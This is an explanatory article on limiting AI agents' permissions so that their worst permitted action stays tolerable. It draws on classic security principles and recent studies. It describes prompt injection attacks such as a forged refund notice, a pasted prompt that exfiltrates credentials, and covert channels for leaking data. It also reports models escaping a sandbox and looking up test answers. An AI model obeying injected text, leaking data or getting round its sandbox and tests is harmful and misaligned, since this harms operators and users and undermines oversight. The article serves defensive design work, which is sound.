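# Designing AI agent systems for the worst action their permissions allow

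## What does it mean to plan for the worst action an agent is allowed to take?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can cause actions such as sending an email, running a command or transferring money. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) use this ability to distinguish agents from ordinary language models, which mostly generate content for people to read. An agent's failures can do far more harm than a wrong answer, so the people who build agents have to decide how much damage a failure could do. One approach, rooted in 1970s security engineering, is to design for the worst permitted action. The designer assumes that the agent will eventually take the most harmful action open to it, and sets its permissions so that even this outcome is tolerable.

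### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent with three tools. A messaging tool fetches customers' messages and sends the agent's replies. An accounts tool takes a customer's name and returns their address and order history. A refund tool takes an order number and an amount, and pays that amount to the card used for the order. The refund tool sets no limit on the amount, because refunds sometimes include postage or a goodwill payment. The shop's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt) are to refund only goods that arrived late or damaged, and never to refund more than the customer paid.

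On an ordinary day a customer writes that a $40 lamp arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, requests a $40 refund and sends an apology.

A permission is an action that the surrounding system will carry out if the agent requests it. The agent therefore has permission to refund $4,000 on the $40 lamp even if the system prompt forbids it, because the refund tool would still pay. The prompt only influences what the agent requests. The agent's authority is broader than its permissions and includes everything it can cause by using them, directly or through other programs and people. If the shop's stock program orders a new lamp whenever a refund is labeled "damaged", the agent can cause purchases without having a purchasing tool. It can also send customers a link to a fake payment page, and some will trust the link because it came from the shop. Engineers use "blast radius" to mean the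 greatest damage that one component can do if it fails or is hijacked.

The shop's engineers can estimate what the agent will probably do by replaying ten thousand old messages and counting the wrong refunds. If they find, say, three, they will have an idea of what everyday errors will cost, but they will have learned almost nothing about the most harmful thing the system would let the agent do. For that they have to read the refund tool's code and the access rules on the customer database, where they would find that nothing stops a $4,000 refund on a lamp.

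The difference between the two questions matters because strangers write the messages the agent reads. Some messages may contain prompt injection, which is text that leads the agent to act against its user's or operator's wishes. A customer might report a cracked lamp and add, in the style of an internal notice, that the shop has approved a refund of $4,000. The model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's message as one continuous text. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model has no built-in division between instructions and data and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text. The article warns that developers may therefore never fully eliminate prompt injection.

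Google has published a working example much like the invented shop. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, Saboo and Dong (2026) describe a demonstration agent that handles returns. An attacker with a $149 order demands a $10,000 refund and asks the agent to run a script that would print secrets from the agent's host machine. Saboo and Dong call system prompts "soft constraints" and put the refund limit in software outside the model.

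### The principle

Write A for the set of action sequences that the system would carry out for the agent, harm(a) for the damage that a sequence a does, and H for the most damage the operator can tolerate over some fixed period, such as a day. The principle tells the designer to choose permissions so that

max { harm(a) : a ∈ A } ≤ H.

The sequence that reaches the maximum is the worst permitted action, however unlikely it may be.

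The rival approach is to estimate the probability p(a) that the agent will choose each sequence, and to keep the average harm, Σ p(a) · harm(a), low. The average can never exceed the maximum, so a designer who has bounded the maximum has also bounded the average, without estimating p. A low average does not bound the maximum, and it is only as reliable as the estimate of p, which can go out of date within hours if the agent reads messages from strangers. Suppose an error costs the shop $5,000 and occurs once in a million messages. It averages half a cent per message, which seems too little to justify a day's work. But that rate was measured on customers who weren't trying to cause the error, and it no longer holds once someone finds a wording that triggers it nearly every time.

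Measured attack success rates change in the same way. *How we contain Claude across products*, by the AI company Anthropic, reports that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against its model Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. After 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted to the model's responses, the success rate against the same model reached 5–6%, which is fifty times higher or more.

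In the formula, the set A includes sequences of actions, because steps that are harmless alone can cause harm together. For example, an agent that can look up addresses and send replies can send one customer's address to another. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) makes the same point about an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository, where each connection may look low-risk on its own. A sequence can also repeat one action, so a cap on each refund does not cap the day's total unless something also limits the number of refunds. The term harm(a) has to include indirect effects through other programs and people, such as the lamps the stock program reorders.

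The designer can lower the maximum by removing sequences from A, for example by making the refund tool reject any sum above the order's price. The designer can also leave a sequence in A but make it less harmful. If the shop holds each refund for a day before paying it, staff can cancel the bad ones they spot. Neither measure reduces the maximum to zero, because an agent that can pay refunds can pay one to the wrong person. Someone at the shop therefore has to be willing to lose the amount H.

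This is close to the older rule of least privilege, by which a component gets only the permissions its task needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) extends that rule to agents by recommending that the permitted scope change as the task changes. Least privilege usually lowers the worst case, but it bases permissions on the task and doesn't guarantee any limit on the remaining harm. If the shop wants an agent that settles warranty claims on $20,000 pianos, even the minimum permissions for the job may allow harm greater than H. An operator who follows least privilege alone could still deploy that agent, while one who plans for the worst permitted action would have to change the job or keep the agent out of it.

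Planning for the worst action an agent is allowed to take does not require a low opinion of the model, just as a shop can limit the refunds its cashiers issue without suspecting them of theft. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) assumes that agents are "benign but fallible" and still traces the danger to tools that carry more authority than the task requires. *Parallax* (2026) treats the agent as fully untrusted and requires the design to hold even if the model's safety training has failed completely. Both assumptions give designers reason to restrict what the surrounding system will carry out. On most days the refund agent will behave well and the worst-case assumption will be false. Designing for the worst case anyway sacrifices some convenience, for instance when a customer has to wait until tomorrow for a large refund, and in some jobs the loss is large.

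### Three causes and one bound

Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attack. All three can reach the refund tool.

User misuse includes carelessness as well as malice. For example, a supervisor tells the agent to refund everyone affected by last week's delay but forgets to say that only one warehouse was delayed, so the agent refunds all of that week's orders.

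In model misbehaviour, the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. The refund agent might misplace a decimal point. Or, if told to reduce the number of open complaints, it might start paying large refunds because customers who get them stop writing. Anthropic reports behaviour like this second example in its Claude models, which have escaped a sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach) to complete a task, and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic says better models do not simply remove the risk. It says they make fewer obvious mistakes but are also better at finding ways around a restriction that its designers never thought to rule out. Model misbehaviour also includes simple misunderstandings. In an example from Díaz and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email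 Mike about a project, and the agent picks the wrong Mike.

External attack covers prompt injection and also conventional hacking of the software around the model.

Preventing each of these at its origin would require clearer instructions from supervisors, a better model and a filter on incoming messages, all of which would have to keep working. The refund tool receives an order number and a sum in every case, so it can stop all of them by rejecting sums above the order's price. In the threat model of *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) assume that the agent may propose any call it can express, because of an attack, a model failure or the ordinary pursuit of its task. They design guarantees that do not depend on telling these causes apart. Anthropic's own example is that if passwords and access keys never enter the sandbox, no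 user, model or attacker can extract them from it.

However, the bound covers only harm that passes through the agent's permissions. A supervisor with a personal login to the payment system can do damage that no restriction on the agent will prevent. The bound also depends on the restriction working. Millstone and colleagues have to trust the platform, the checking software and the systems behind it, and they don't claim to handle a compromise of the platform or the checking software.

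### Limits and layers

Restrictions sometimes fail. The refund tool's check might contain a bug, or an employee might raise the ceiling for a holiday sale and forget to lower it in January. Defence in depth means using several safeguards, so that one failure does not by itself cause the harm. This is different from bounding the worst permitted action, though people often confuse the two. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six government agencies, treats defence in depth and the containment of blast radius under separate headings.

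The shop could add a daily refund ceiling at its payment provider, which would limit how much it could lose in a day even if the refund tool's own check broke. This is an example of external enforcement, a barrier outside the model that blocks an action regardless of what the model outputs. Egress control is another example, and it restricts where data may be sent from the agent's environment. The shop could also add a classifier that scans messages for injected instructions. Like training and system prompts, a classifier is a model-level safeguard. It makes a harmful refund less likely but not impossible, so it doesn't reduce the most the shop could lose in a day.

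Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured the difference in a simulation with 13 tasks and 12 tools. Their strictest monitor, a program outside the model, allowed only tool calls that the user's task justified. With this monitor alone, disguised injections succeeded in 4% of single attempts. When the researchers added a technique that marks untrusted text for the model and a detector for injected instructions, success fell to 0.3%, while completion of harmless tasks dropped from 98% to 93%. Then they simulated a fully compromised model, which obeys the attacker every time and tries every attack in the study's library. It succeeded in 23.1% of episodes, with or without the extra safeguards. Average harm was also the same, at 0.69 on a scale of 10, with no severe actions. The successful attacks were misuses of permitted actions,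 such as a false report or an email with a phishing link.

The second result is close to true by definition, since a safeguard that works on the model can't help when the model always obeys the attacker. But an operator could easily mistake the 0.3% for the worst case, and would be badly wrong. The extra safeguards were still useful, and the shop would want something like them, because it would soon go out of business if it lost its tolerable maximum every day.

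### How companies state it now

The largest sellers of AI now promote versions of the principle. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, published on 10 October, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), argues that companies should treat advanced models as they treat employees with access to important systems. His reason is that any sufficiently capable actor, even if not necessarily malicious, can make mistakes or come under somebody else's control. Engineers cannot trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or settings the way they can trace a fault in conventional software to particular code, and a company that deploys a model remains responsible despite the provider's assurances. Nadella concludes that the controls over what a model can access and do must sit outside it, and that "we must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start."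 Microsoft's security guidance had already adopted this assumption from network security, where the company lists "assume breach" among its basic principles.

Nadella sets out seven principles, but only two, independent controls and containment, bear directly on the worst permitted action. The others are using more than one model, recording what models do, testing, auditing and disclosing incidents, which mostly help people notice a failure or reconstruct it. Nadella compares containment to an emergency brake that lets an authorised person stop a model in the middle of a task, which is weaker than a fixed limit on harm. The refund agent could issue a great many refunds before anyone stopped it, and without a ceiling in the payment system, the loss would depend on how quickly somebody noticed. Nadella proposes no figure for tolerable harm and no way to work one out.

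OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) compares an AI agent to a customer support worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Customers lie to this worker or threaten harm to get a refund. The employer supplies rules but expects that some customers will mislead the worker anyway, so deterministic systems (ordinary software with fixed rules) cap the refunds a customer can receive and flag likely phishing emails. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls they would place on a human in the same position, then build those.

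The comparison rests on the argument that injection has come to resemble a confidence trick. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 was a friendly email about restructuring materials. In testing, it worked on ChatGPT half the time when the user asked for research on the day's emails. Catching such messages with a filter is the same problem as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the context it needs. OpenAI has therefore added a mechanism that checks whether information from a conversation is about to be sent to a third party, and if so either blocks the transmission or asks the user to confirm it. This is not a hard limit, because a user can confirm a bad transmission. OpenAI also says that most attacks it knows of fail earlier, because safety training leads the model to refuse. Anthropic recommends the opposite order, containing the agent through its environment first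 and then steering the model's behaviour.

The comparison with human workers helps in deciding which controls to build, but it is less useful for deciding how large the limits should be. Someone who fools one support worker has to start again with the next, while a message that fools the refund agent may work on every copy of it, at any hour. A cap on refunds per customer also doesn't limit the total someone can take if they can create enough accounts.

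Both companies sell agent products. *Securing Azure AI Agents* (SudhaS, 2026) promotes the identity and access controls in Microsoft's own agent service, and the protections that OpenAI describes belong to ChatGPT and its Atlas browser. Microsoft sells the kind of controls outside the model that it says customers need, and Nadella's point about responsibility puts much of the burden on the customer. But admitting that the model can be fooled is awkward for a company that sells AI, which makes the admission easier to believe. David C, who writes for a government agency, had reached much the same position some months earlier and tells designers to assess the impact of an injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. If the system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after designers have reduced it, a language model may be the wrong choice.

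## Where does the principle come from in security engineering?

Most of the ideas behind planning for the worst permitted action date from the early 1970s, when organisations began letting many people share one computer. Earlier machines mostly served one user at a time, so staff could guard each job according to how secret it was. On a shared machine, different people's programs were in memory at the same time, and only the operating system kept them apart.

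### Hostile users and the reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted to process secret and unclassified work on the same machines, and some of the intended users had no security clearance. It commissioned a panel of specialists to work out what this would require. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that the commercial systems of the day were unfit for this use because their designers "never considered other than a benign environment". Their controls contained accidents, such as a faulty program writing over another program's memory, but did little against a user who deliberately wrote a program to take over the operating system.

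Anderson used the term "malicious user" regardless of motive. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* explains that the panel did not need to distinguish a foreign agent from a disgruntled employee, and that the term avoided futile arguments about motives. Millstone and colleagues take the same approach to AI agents.

Some organisations already tested their systems with "tiger teams", groups of specialists who tried to break in, and every team Anderson knew of had succeeded. Anderson put little weight on the method because repairing the flaws a team found gave no assurance that it had found them all. If a team ever failed, the owner would learn only that the system's security was unknown. Replaying old customer messages through a refund agent likewise can't show that the agent is secure.

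The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The list can be a matrix M, with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (such as a file). A request by subject s to perform operation r on object o goes ahead only if r appears in the entry M[s, o]. Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, it must run on every reference, including those the operating system makes on a user's behalf, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they can't know that it works.

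The HIS 635, a Honeywell machine of the time, shows how demanding these requirements are. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory. But to read input or write output, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check switched off, so the mechanism was not always in force. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify.

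A refund tool that compares each refund amount with the order's price is a small reference monitor. The model cannot edit it, every refund passes through it, and an engineer can read all of it in a minute. Anderson's scheme assumes that the system knows who each user is and that the hardware works. It also enforces whatever permissions are in the matrix, including unwise ones.

### Leaks from a program that needs the data

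A reference monitor controls what a program may reach. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) addresses what the program does with data it has legitimately received. Suppose a customer runs somebody else's program, which Lampson calls the service, on confidential records. The customer has to give the service access to the records for it to do its work, but the service may then pass them to its owner. If the service gives wrong answers, the customer can use them as evidence to claim compensation, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to let an arbitrary program run on confidential data while making it unable to leak that data.

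Lampson listed ways a service can leak data to its owner. It can store the data until the owner calls the service, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or send the owner a message. It can encode the data in its bill, which the owner has to see. It can open and close files in a pattern that another program detects by finding them locked. It can also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, so that a program running at the same time can detect the pattern from the machine's speed. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information.

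A rule forbidding the service to call any other program would block these routes, but Lampson rejected it as impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He instead proposed that every program the service calls must be trusted or confined as well, and that the customer must determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels. Since this can take a lot of resources, he suggested limiting how much information the covert channels can carry for a customer willing to accept some leakage. This is an early example of setting a tolerable maximum when preventing all leakage would take too many resources.

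The same arithmetic applies to an agent. Suppose it may open any of 1,024 pages on an attacker's website. Each choice of page conveys up to log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to the attacker, so the agent can leak a 16-digit card number, which takes about 53 bits, in six visits without sending anyone a message.

### The principles of 1975

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for designing protection. It expanded an article in which Saltzer had drawn five principles from Multics, an early shared computer system, according to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*. Saltzer and Schroeder started from the premise that "no one knows how to build a system without flaws", so a designer should try to make the flaws fewer and less serious. Five of the eight principles bear most directly on agents.

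Least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody has misused a privilege. For example, an agent that summarises a mailbox should be able to read mail but not send it.

Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless somebody has granted it. This makes a designer's omissions easier to notice. A user soon complains if something is missing from a list of permitted items, but if something is missing from a list of forbidden items, the access goes through and perhaps nobody notices. A coding agent should therefore have a list of commands it may run instead of a list of commands it may not. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965 and later chaired Anderson's panel.

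Complete mediation is close to Anderson's requirement that the monitor run on every reference. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn about saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. If staff withdraw an agent's access to customer records, its next lookup should fail, even in the middle of a task.

Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to open a lock instead of one. Banks use it for safe-deposit boxes, and armed forces use it for nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. When different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. A shop could require a manager to approve any refund above $500 that an agent requests, but the approval adds no protection if the agent can also use the manager's account.

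Economy of mechanism is a preference for small and simple designs. It matters more for security code than for other software because ordinary use does not reveal unwanted ways in, so somebody has to find them by reading the code line by line. An engineer can do that with twenty lines of code that compare a refund with a price, but not with a second language model that judges whether a refund looks reasonable.

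Saltzer and Schroeder also considered measuring security by the effort an attacker would need. This is easy for a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. A computer making a million guesses a second exhausts them in under half a second. But attackers defeat many protection mechanisms by waiting for a hardware failure or finding a mistake in the implementation, and how long that takes is very hard to estimate reliably. Anyone who estimates how often an agent will do harm under attack faces the same difficulty.

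Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and none of the eight sets a limit on the harm that remains.

### The confused deputy

A program can pass every access check and still do damage at somebody else's request. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

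1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for the machine, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The engineers wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used, so they made the compiler record them in a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory.
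3. Tymshare also kept its billing records in SYSX, in a file called BILL.
4. A user who had learned that name ran the compiler and gave BILL as the destination for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output went over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

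The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission over SYSX and the user's permissions, and had no way to indicate which one a request relied on. Checking the compiler's identity more carefully would not have helped, because the request did come from the compiler and the compiler did have permission.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to put output in SYSX, but some users may have a legitimate reason to put it there. It could refuse the name BILL, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file arrived. Access lists, which record who may use each file, do not solve the problem either, though Hardy leaves readers to work out why. Taking the compiler off the list for BILL protects BILL, but the compiler has to stay on the list for the statistics file, and a user can name that file instead. Tymshare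 added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file. The user would have to supply one for the debugging output's destination, so a user without a capability for BILL could not direct the output there. Hardy's employer sold a system built this way, which gave him a commercial interest in the idea, but his reasoning holds up independently of the product.

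An agent that reads email is in much the same position as the compiler. A stranger who cannot open the user's files can email an agent that can, and ask for one of them. If the agent complies, the file server receives a valid request from an authorised agent. The agent is also harder to fix, because the compiler handled the user's file name at known points in its code, whereas a language model may act on any text it reads. Capabilities protect a file completely if the agent has none for it, but they do less if the agent has capabilities for several files and the stranger's message can influence which one it uses.

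### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH is free software for logging in to a computer over a network. Its server program has to accept connections from strangers. To check passwords and start sessions, it also needs superuser privileges, which give control of the whole machine. When a single process did both jobs, one programming error could give a stranger that control. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they split the server into separate processes.

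A process called the monitor keeps the privileges, and an unprivileged child process handles data from the network. Until the user has logged in, the child runs under an otherwise unused identity and can see only an empty, read-only directory. To do anything that needs privilege, it has to send the monitor a request from a short list, which changes with the stage of the login. For example, the child can request a password check and one signature made with the server's private key, but it never receives the key. If the child sends a request that is not valid at the current stage, the monitor shuts down. Anthropic's practice of keeping passwords out of an agent's sandbox follows the same pattern.

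Provos and colleagues then assumed that an attacker had gained complete control of the child, and considered what the attacker could do. The attacker could tie up the machine's resources or open connections to other computers on the local network, and preventing either would require additional controls. To become superuser, the attacker would need another flaw in the monitor or the operating system.

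Dividing OpenSSH this way required only small changes to the code and barely slowed it. The programmers changed about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. Sending a 10 MB file without compression took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989. Afterwards, two thirds of the code, counting outside libraries, ran without privileges. Provos and colleagues examined five known flaws and found that the division would have stopped attackers from using any of them to become superuser. One of the flaws was in a compression library that no audit of OpenSSH itself would have covered. The designers chose these test cases themselves, which is a reason for some caution, but some of the flaws were unknown when they wrote the code.

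The privileged third remained a danger. In July 2024 an advisory on the Openwall (2024) mailing list described a flaw in the server's privileged code that let someone without an account run programs as superuser. OpenSSH's developers had fixed the same flaw after a report in 2006, then accidentally removed the fix in a later version. Dividing a program limits what an attacker gains by compromising the unprivileged part, but the monitor still has to be correct, which is why Anderson wanted it small.

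OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory, and its developers are still extending it. OpenSSH's *release 10.0* (2025) moved the login code into a separate program so it no longer shares memory with the code for the rest of the connection. OpenSSH's *release 10.4* (2026) belatedly applied fail-safe defaults. On Linux, a server built to use a sandbox now stops if it cannot turn the sandbox on, whereas earlier versions logged the error and kept running.

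### Assume breach and zero trust

Privilege separation starts from the assumption that an attacker controls one process. "Assume breach", which Microsoft now applies to AI models, extends that assumption to a company's whole network. Companies used to guard the edge of the network and largely trust whatever was inside it. Remote work, employees' own devices and cloud services have made the edge hard to locate. Rose's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore puts the protection around individual resources, such as services and accounts, instead of sections of the network. A laptop's user needs permission to open a particular file whether the laptop is in the office or a café, and an intruder who gets into one machine does not automatically get into the next. NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators to build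 19 example zero trust systems from commercial technology.

Zero trust solves only part of the problem for agents. A hijacked agent still has valid credentials and runs on an approved machine, so it passes the checks, as Hardy's compiler did. The damage then depends on how much those credentials allow.

### Defence in depth

Defence in depth has a separate origin in military planning. Defenders prepare several positions behind one another instead of holding one strong line, so an attacker who breaks through the first has lost time and strength before reaching the next. The German army reorganised its Western Front along these lines in the winter of 1916–17.

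Nuclear engineers adopted the term for protection against equipment failures and human error. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10), a 1996 report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels. Operators try to prevent abnormal operation, then to detect and control it, then to control the accidents the plant's designers planned for. If those measures fail, they try to limit a severe accident, and finally to protect the public from a release of radioactive material. Each level exists in case the ones before it fail, so the group stresses that the levels should be independent. A price check in the refund tool and a daily ceiling at the payment provider are not independent if one stolen administrator password can change both.

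Computer security has long relied on layers of defense. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) draw on that history in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* to argue that strengthening one component, such as the model, is rarely enough. They want deterministic controls at several levels, including the operating system, the application and the network.

### What carries over to agents

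Anderson assumed that a malicious user could write any program, Lampson wanted to confine "an arbitrary program", and Provos and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the child process. None of them relied on predicting what the untrusted part would do, so their methods still work when that part is a language model, which chooses an agent's actions at run time instead of following fixed code. The old principles also describe recent failures well. Christodorescu and colleagues matched each of 11 attacks on real agent systems to the principles it violated. For example, they found that a theft of data through Microsoft Copilot violated least privilege, complete mediation and secure information flow.

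Deciding what to permit is much harder for agents than for earlier systems. In Anderson's scheme, an outside authority filled in the matrix, drawing on military clearances. On an Android phone, an app's developer knows what the app is for and declares the permissions it needs, and other people can inspect the code to check whether it does need them. An agent has no fixed program to inspect, and its task arrives in ordinary language. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment "that we're done" on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The least privilege for this task is access to only that issue and its comment box. Nobody could have written that rule before the user typed the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions. Restarting the agent would be safe but would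 erase its context, while keeping the context means choosing new permissions while that context contains text written by strangers.

The right place for the check can also be unclear. Many browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. The check has to go where the system can tell what the action does, for instance on the messages the browser sends to the website.

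A designer also cannot bar all outside instructions, because an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool, much as a web browser has to run scripts that arrive with a page. Browsers track which address a script came from and restrict what it can access. Christodorescu and colleagues find that current agents have no equally dependable way to establish where an instruction came from or isolate its effects.

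One response is to have a language model read each task and write the permissions for it. The model then becomes part of the reference monitor, and nobody can test it as completely as Anderson required. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if such a monitor correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. A designer can still use the model without relying on it to limit the worst case. People fix an outer set of permitted action sequences, A, in ordinary software, and the model may only narrow it to a smaller set B for each task. If the model narrows A badly, the agent may lack a permission it needs or keep one it should have lost. But because B lies within A, the maximum of harm(a) over B still cannot exceed the maximum over A, which people accepted when they fixed A.

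## How does limiting an agent differ from instructing it to avoid harm?

Suppose the online shop lets its refund agent correct customers' details but wants to ensure it never deletes a customer record. The shop could add "never delete customer records" to the system prompt. It could also remove the delete permission from the database account the agent uses. On an ordinary day, the agent deletes nothing under either measure.

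The two differ when the model outputs a delete request despite the instruction. The database never receives the prompt, so it carries out any delete request from an account with the right to delete. With the restricted credential, the account lacks that right, and the database returns an error however many times the model repeats the request. In the notation used earlier, the prompt lowers the probability p(a) of a harmful sequence, while the credential removes that sequence from the set A.

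The credential has to block every command that could cause the harm. An agent that cannot delete a record but can overwrite it could still replace every field with blanks, and the shop would lose the record. Read-only access prevents both, and Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access far more broadly than one that writes to a live database. The refund agent needs to correct addresses, so the shop might let it change only the address field. The agent could then garble addresses, but it could not alter order histories.

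### The argument from miss rates

The case for preferring a limit to an instruction has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Every model-level safeguard fails on some fraction of occasions. This fraction, the miss rate, is above zero.
2. Attackers and long deployments supply many occasions.
3. Some harms are intolerable even once.
4. Those harms therefore need a limit that does not depend on the model's choice.

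If the miss rate is p and the occasions are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n occasions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows for any p above zero. The conclusion applies only to the harms in the third premise, so a shop that can absorb a few mistaken $40 refunds may rely on the prompt to prevent them.

### Whether the miss rate can be zero

A language model converts its scores for possible tokens into probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so it gives a delete request some chance of appearing. This is only a weak reason to think the miss rate is never exactly zero, because that chance could be one in a trillion trillion, and many systems discard very unlikely tokens before picking one. It matters much more whether somebody can find an input that makes the harmful output likely.

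Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get forbidden output from a model). The defences included specially worded prompts, extra training and filters that screen a model's input or output. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence and run with plenty of computing power succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers also held a contest with over 500 people. In a subset of cases used to compare people with automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the people collectively succeeded every time.

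These attackers had generous resources, and in some tests they knew exactly how the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, and many real attackers would be less successful. Still, the near-zero attack success rates in the original papers were a very poor guide to how well the defences would hold up. Nasr and colleagues draw much the same lesson that Anderson drew from tiger teams, which is that testing cannot prove a defence secure, even when it fails to break it.

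OpenAI, which sells a browser agent, acknowledges in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Recent tests show that a developer can stop every attack on a particular list, but attackers can use other attacks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, includes another browser test of Opus 5, with 110 scenarios, in which 2.09% of attempts succeeded with the extra safeguards switched off and none succeeded with them on.

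### An attack with nothing to detect

The miss rate also depends heavily on the kind of attack. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher ran a controlled phishing exercise on the company's staff. The researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. Over 25 runs of the same prompt, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

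Anthropic's model-level defences look for actions that conflict with what the user wants. An instruction hidden in a web page can stand out because the user never asked for it. In the exercise, the user had pasted in the instruction themselves, so the defences had no conflict to detect, and the model deferred to the user and carried it out. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

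Sending credentials to an unfamiliar address is odd no matter who asks, and a careful contractor might have questioned the request. Developers could train a model to question it too. But programmers sometimes have legitimate reasons to move credentials between machines, and a model that always refused would get in their way. If the model complied whenever it was given a plausible explanation, attackers would make one up.

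The 24 out of 25 figure comes from a single prompt that its author designed to work, so it doesn't estimate how often Claude leaks credentials in general. But it is far higher than the 0.1% success rate that Anthropic reports for single injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7. Two limits outside the model would have stopped the theft, one keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach and the other blocking the outgoing message. Neither limit depends on knowing what the user intended.

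### A hundred attempts

The success rate against Opus 4.7 rose from about 0.1% on one attempt to between 5% and 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. If the attempts were independent, the rate after 100 would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. The actual rate is lower, although one would expect it to be higher because the attacker learns from each failure.

Part of the explanation may be that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose that each attempt has a one in 80 chance of success in 8% of scenarios, and that no attempt ever works in the other 92%. The average success rate per attempt is 0.08 × 1/80 = 0.1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has broken 72% of the weak scenarios and none of the others, or 5.7% of the total. Whenever success rates differ between scenarios, repeated attempts break fewer of them than they would if every scenario had the average rate, because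 many attempts go to scenarios that will not break. Rounding may also contribute, since a true rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1%, and 100 independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once 5.4% of the time.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, 38% would have succeeded within ten and 99% within 100, a difference too large for rounding to explain.

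So the formula can overstate the danger to one target, but attackers can target many agents at once. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and it will reach every agent that summarises one of them. If 8% of those agents are vulnerable, the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which ones.

### Newer models

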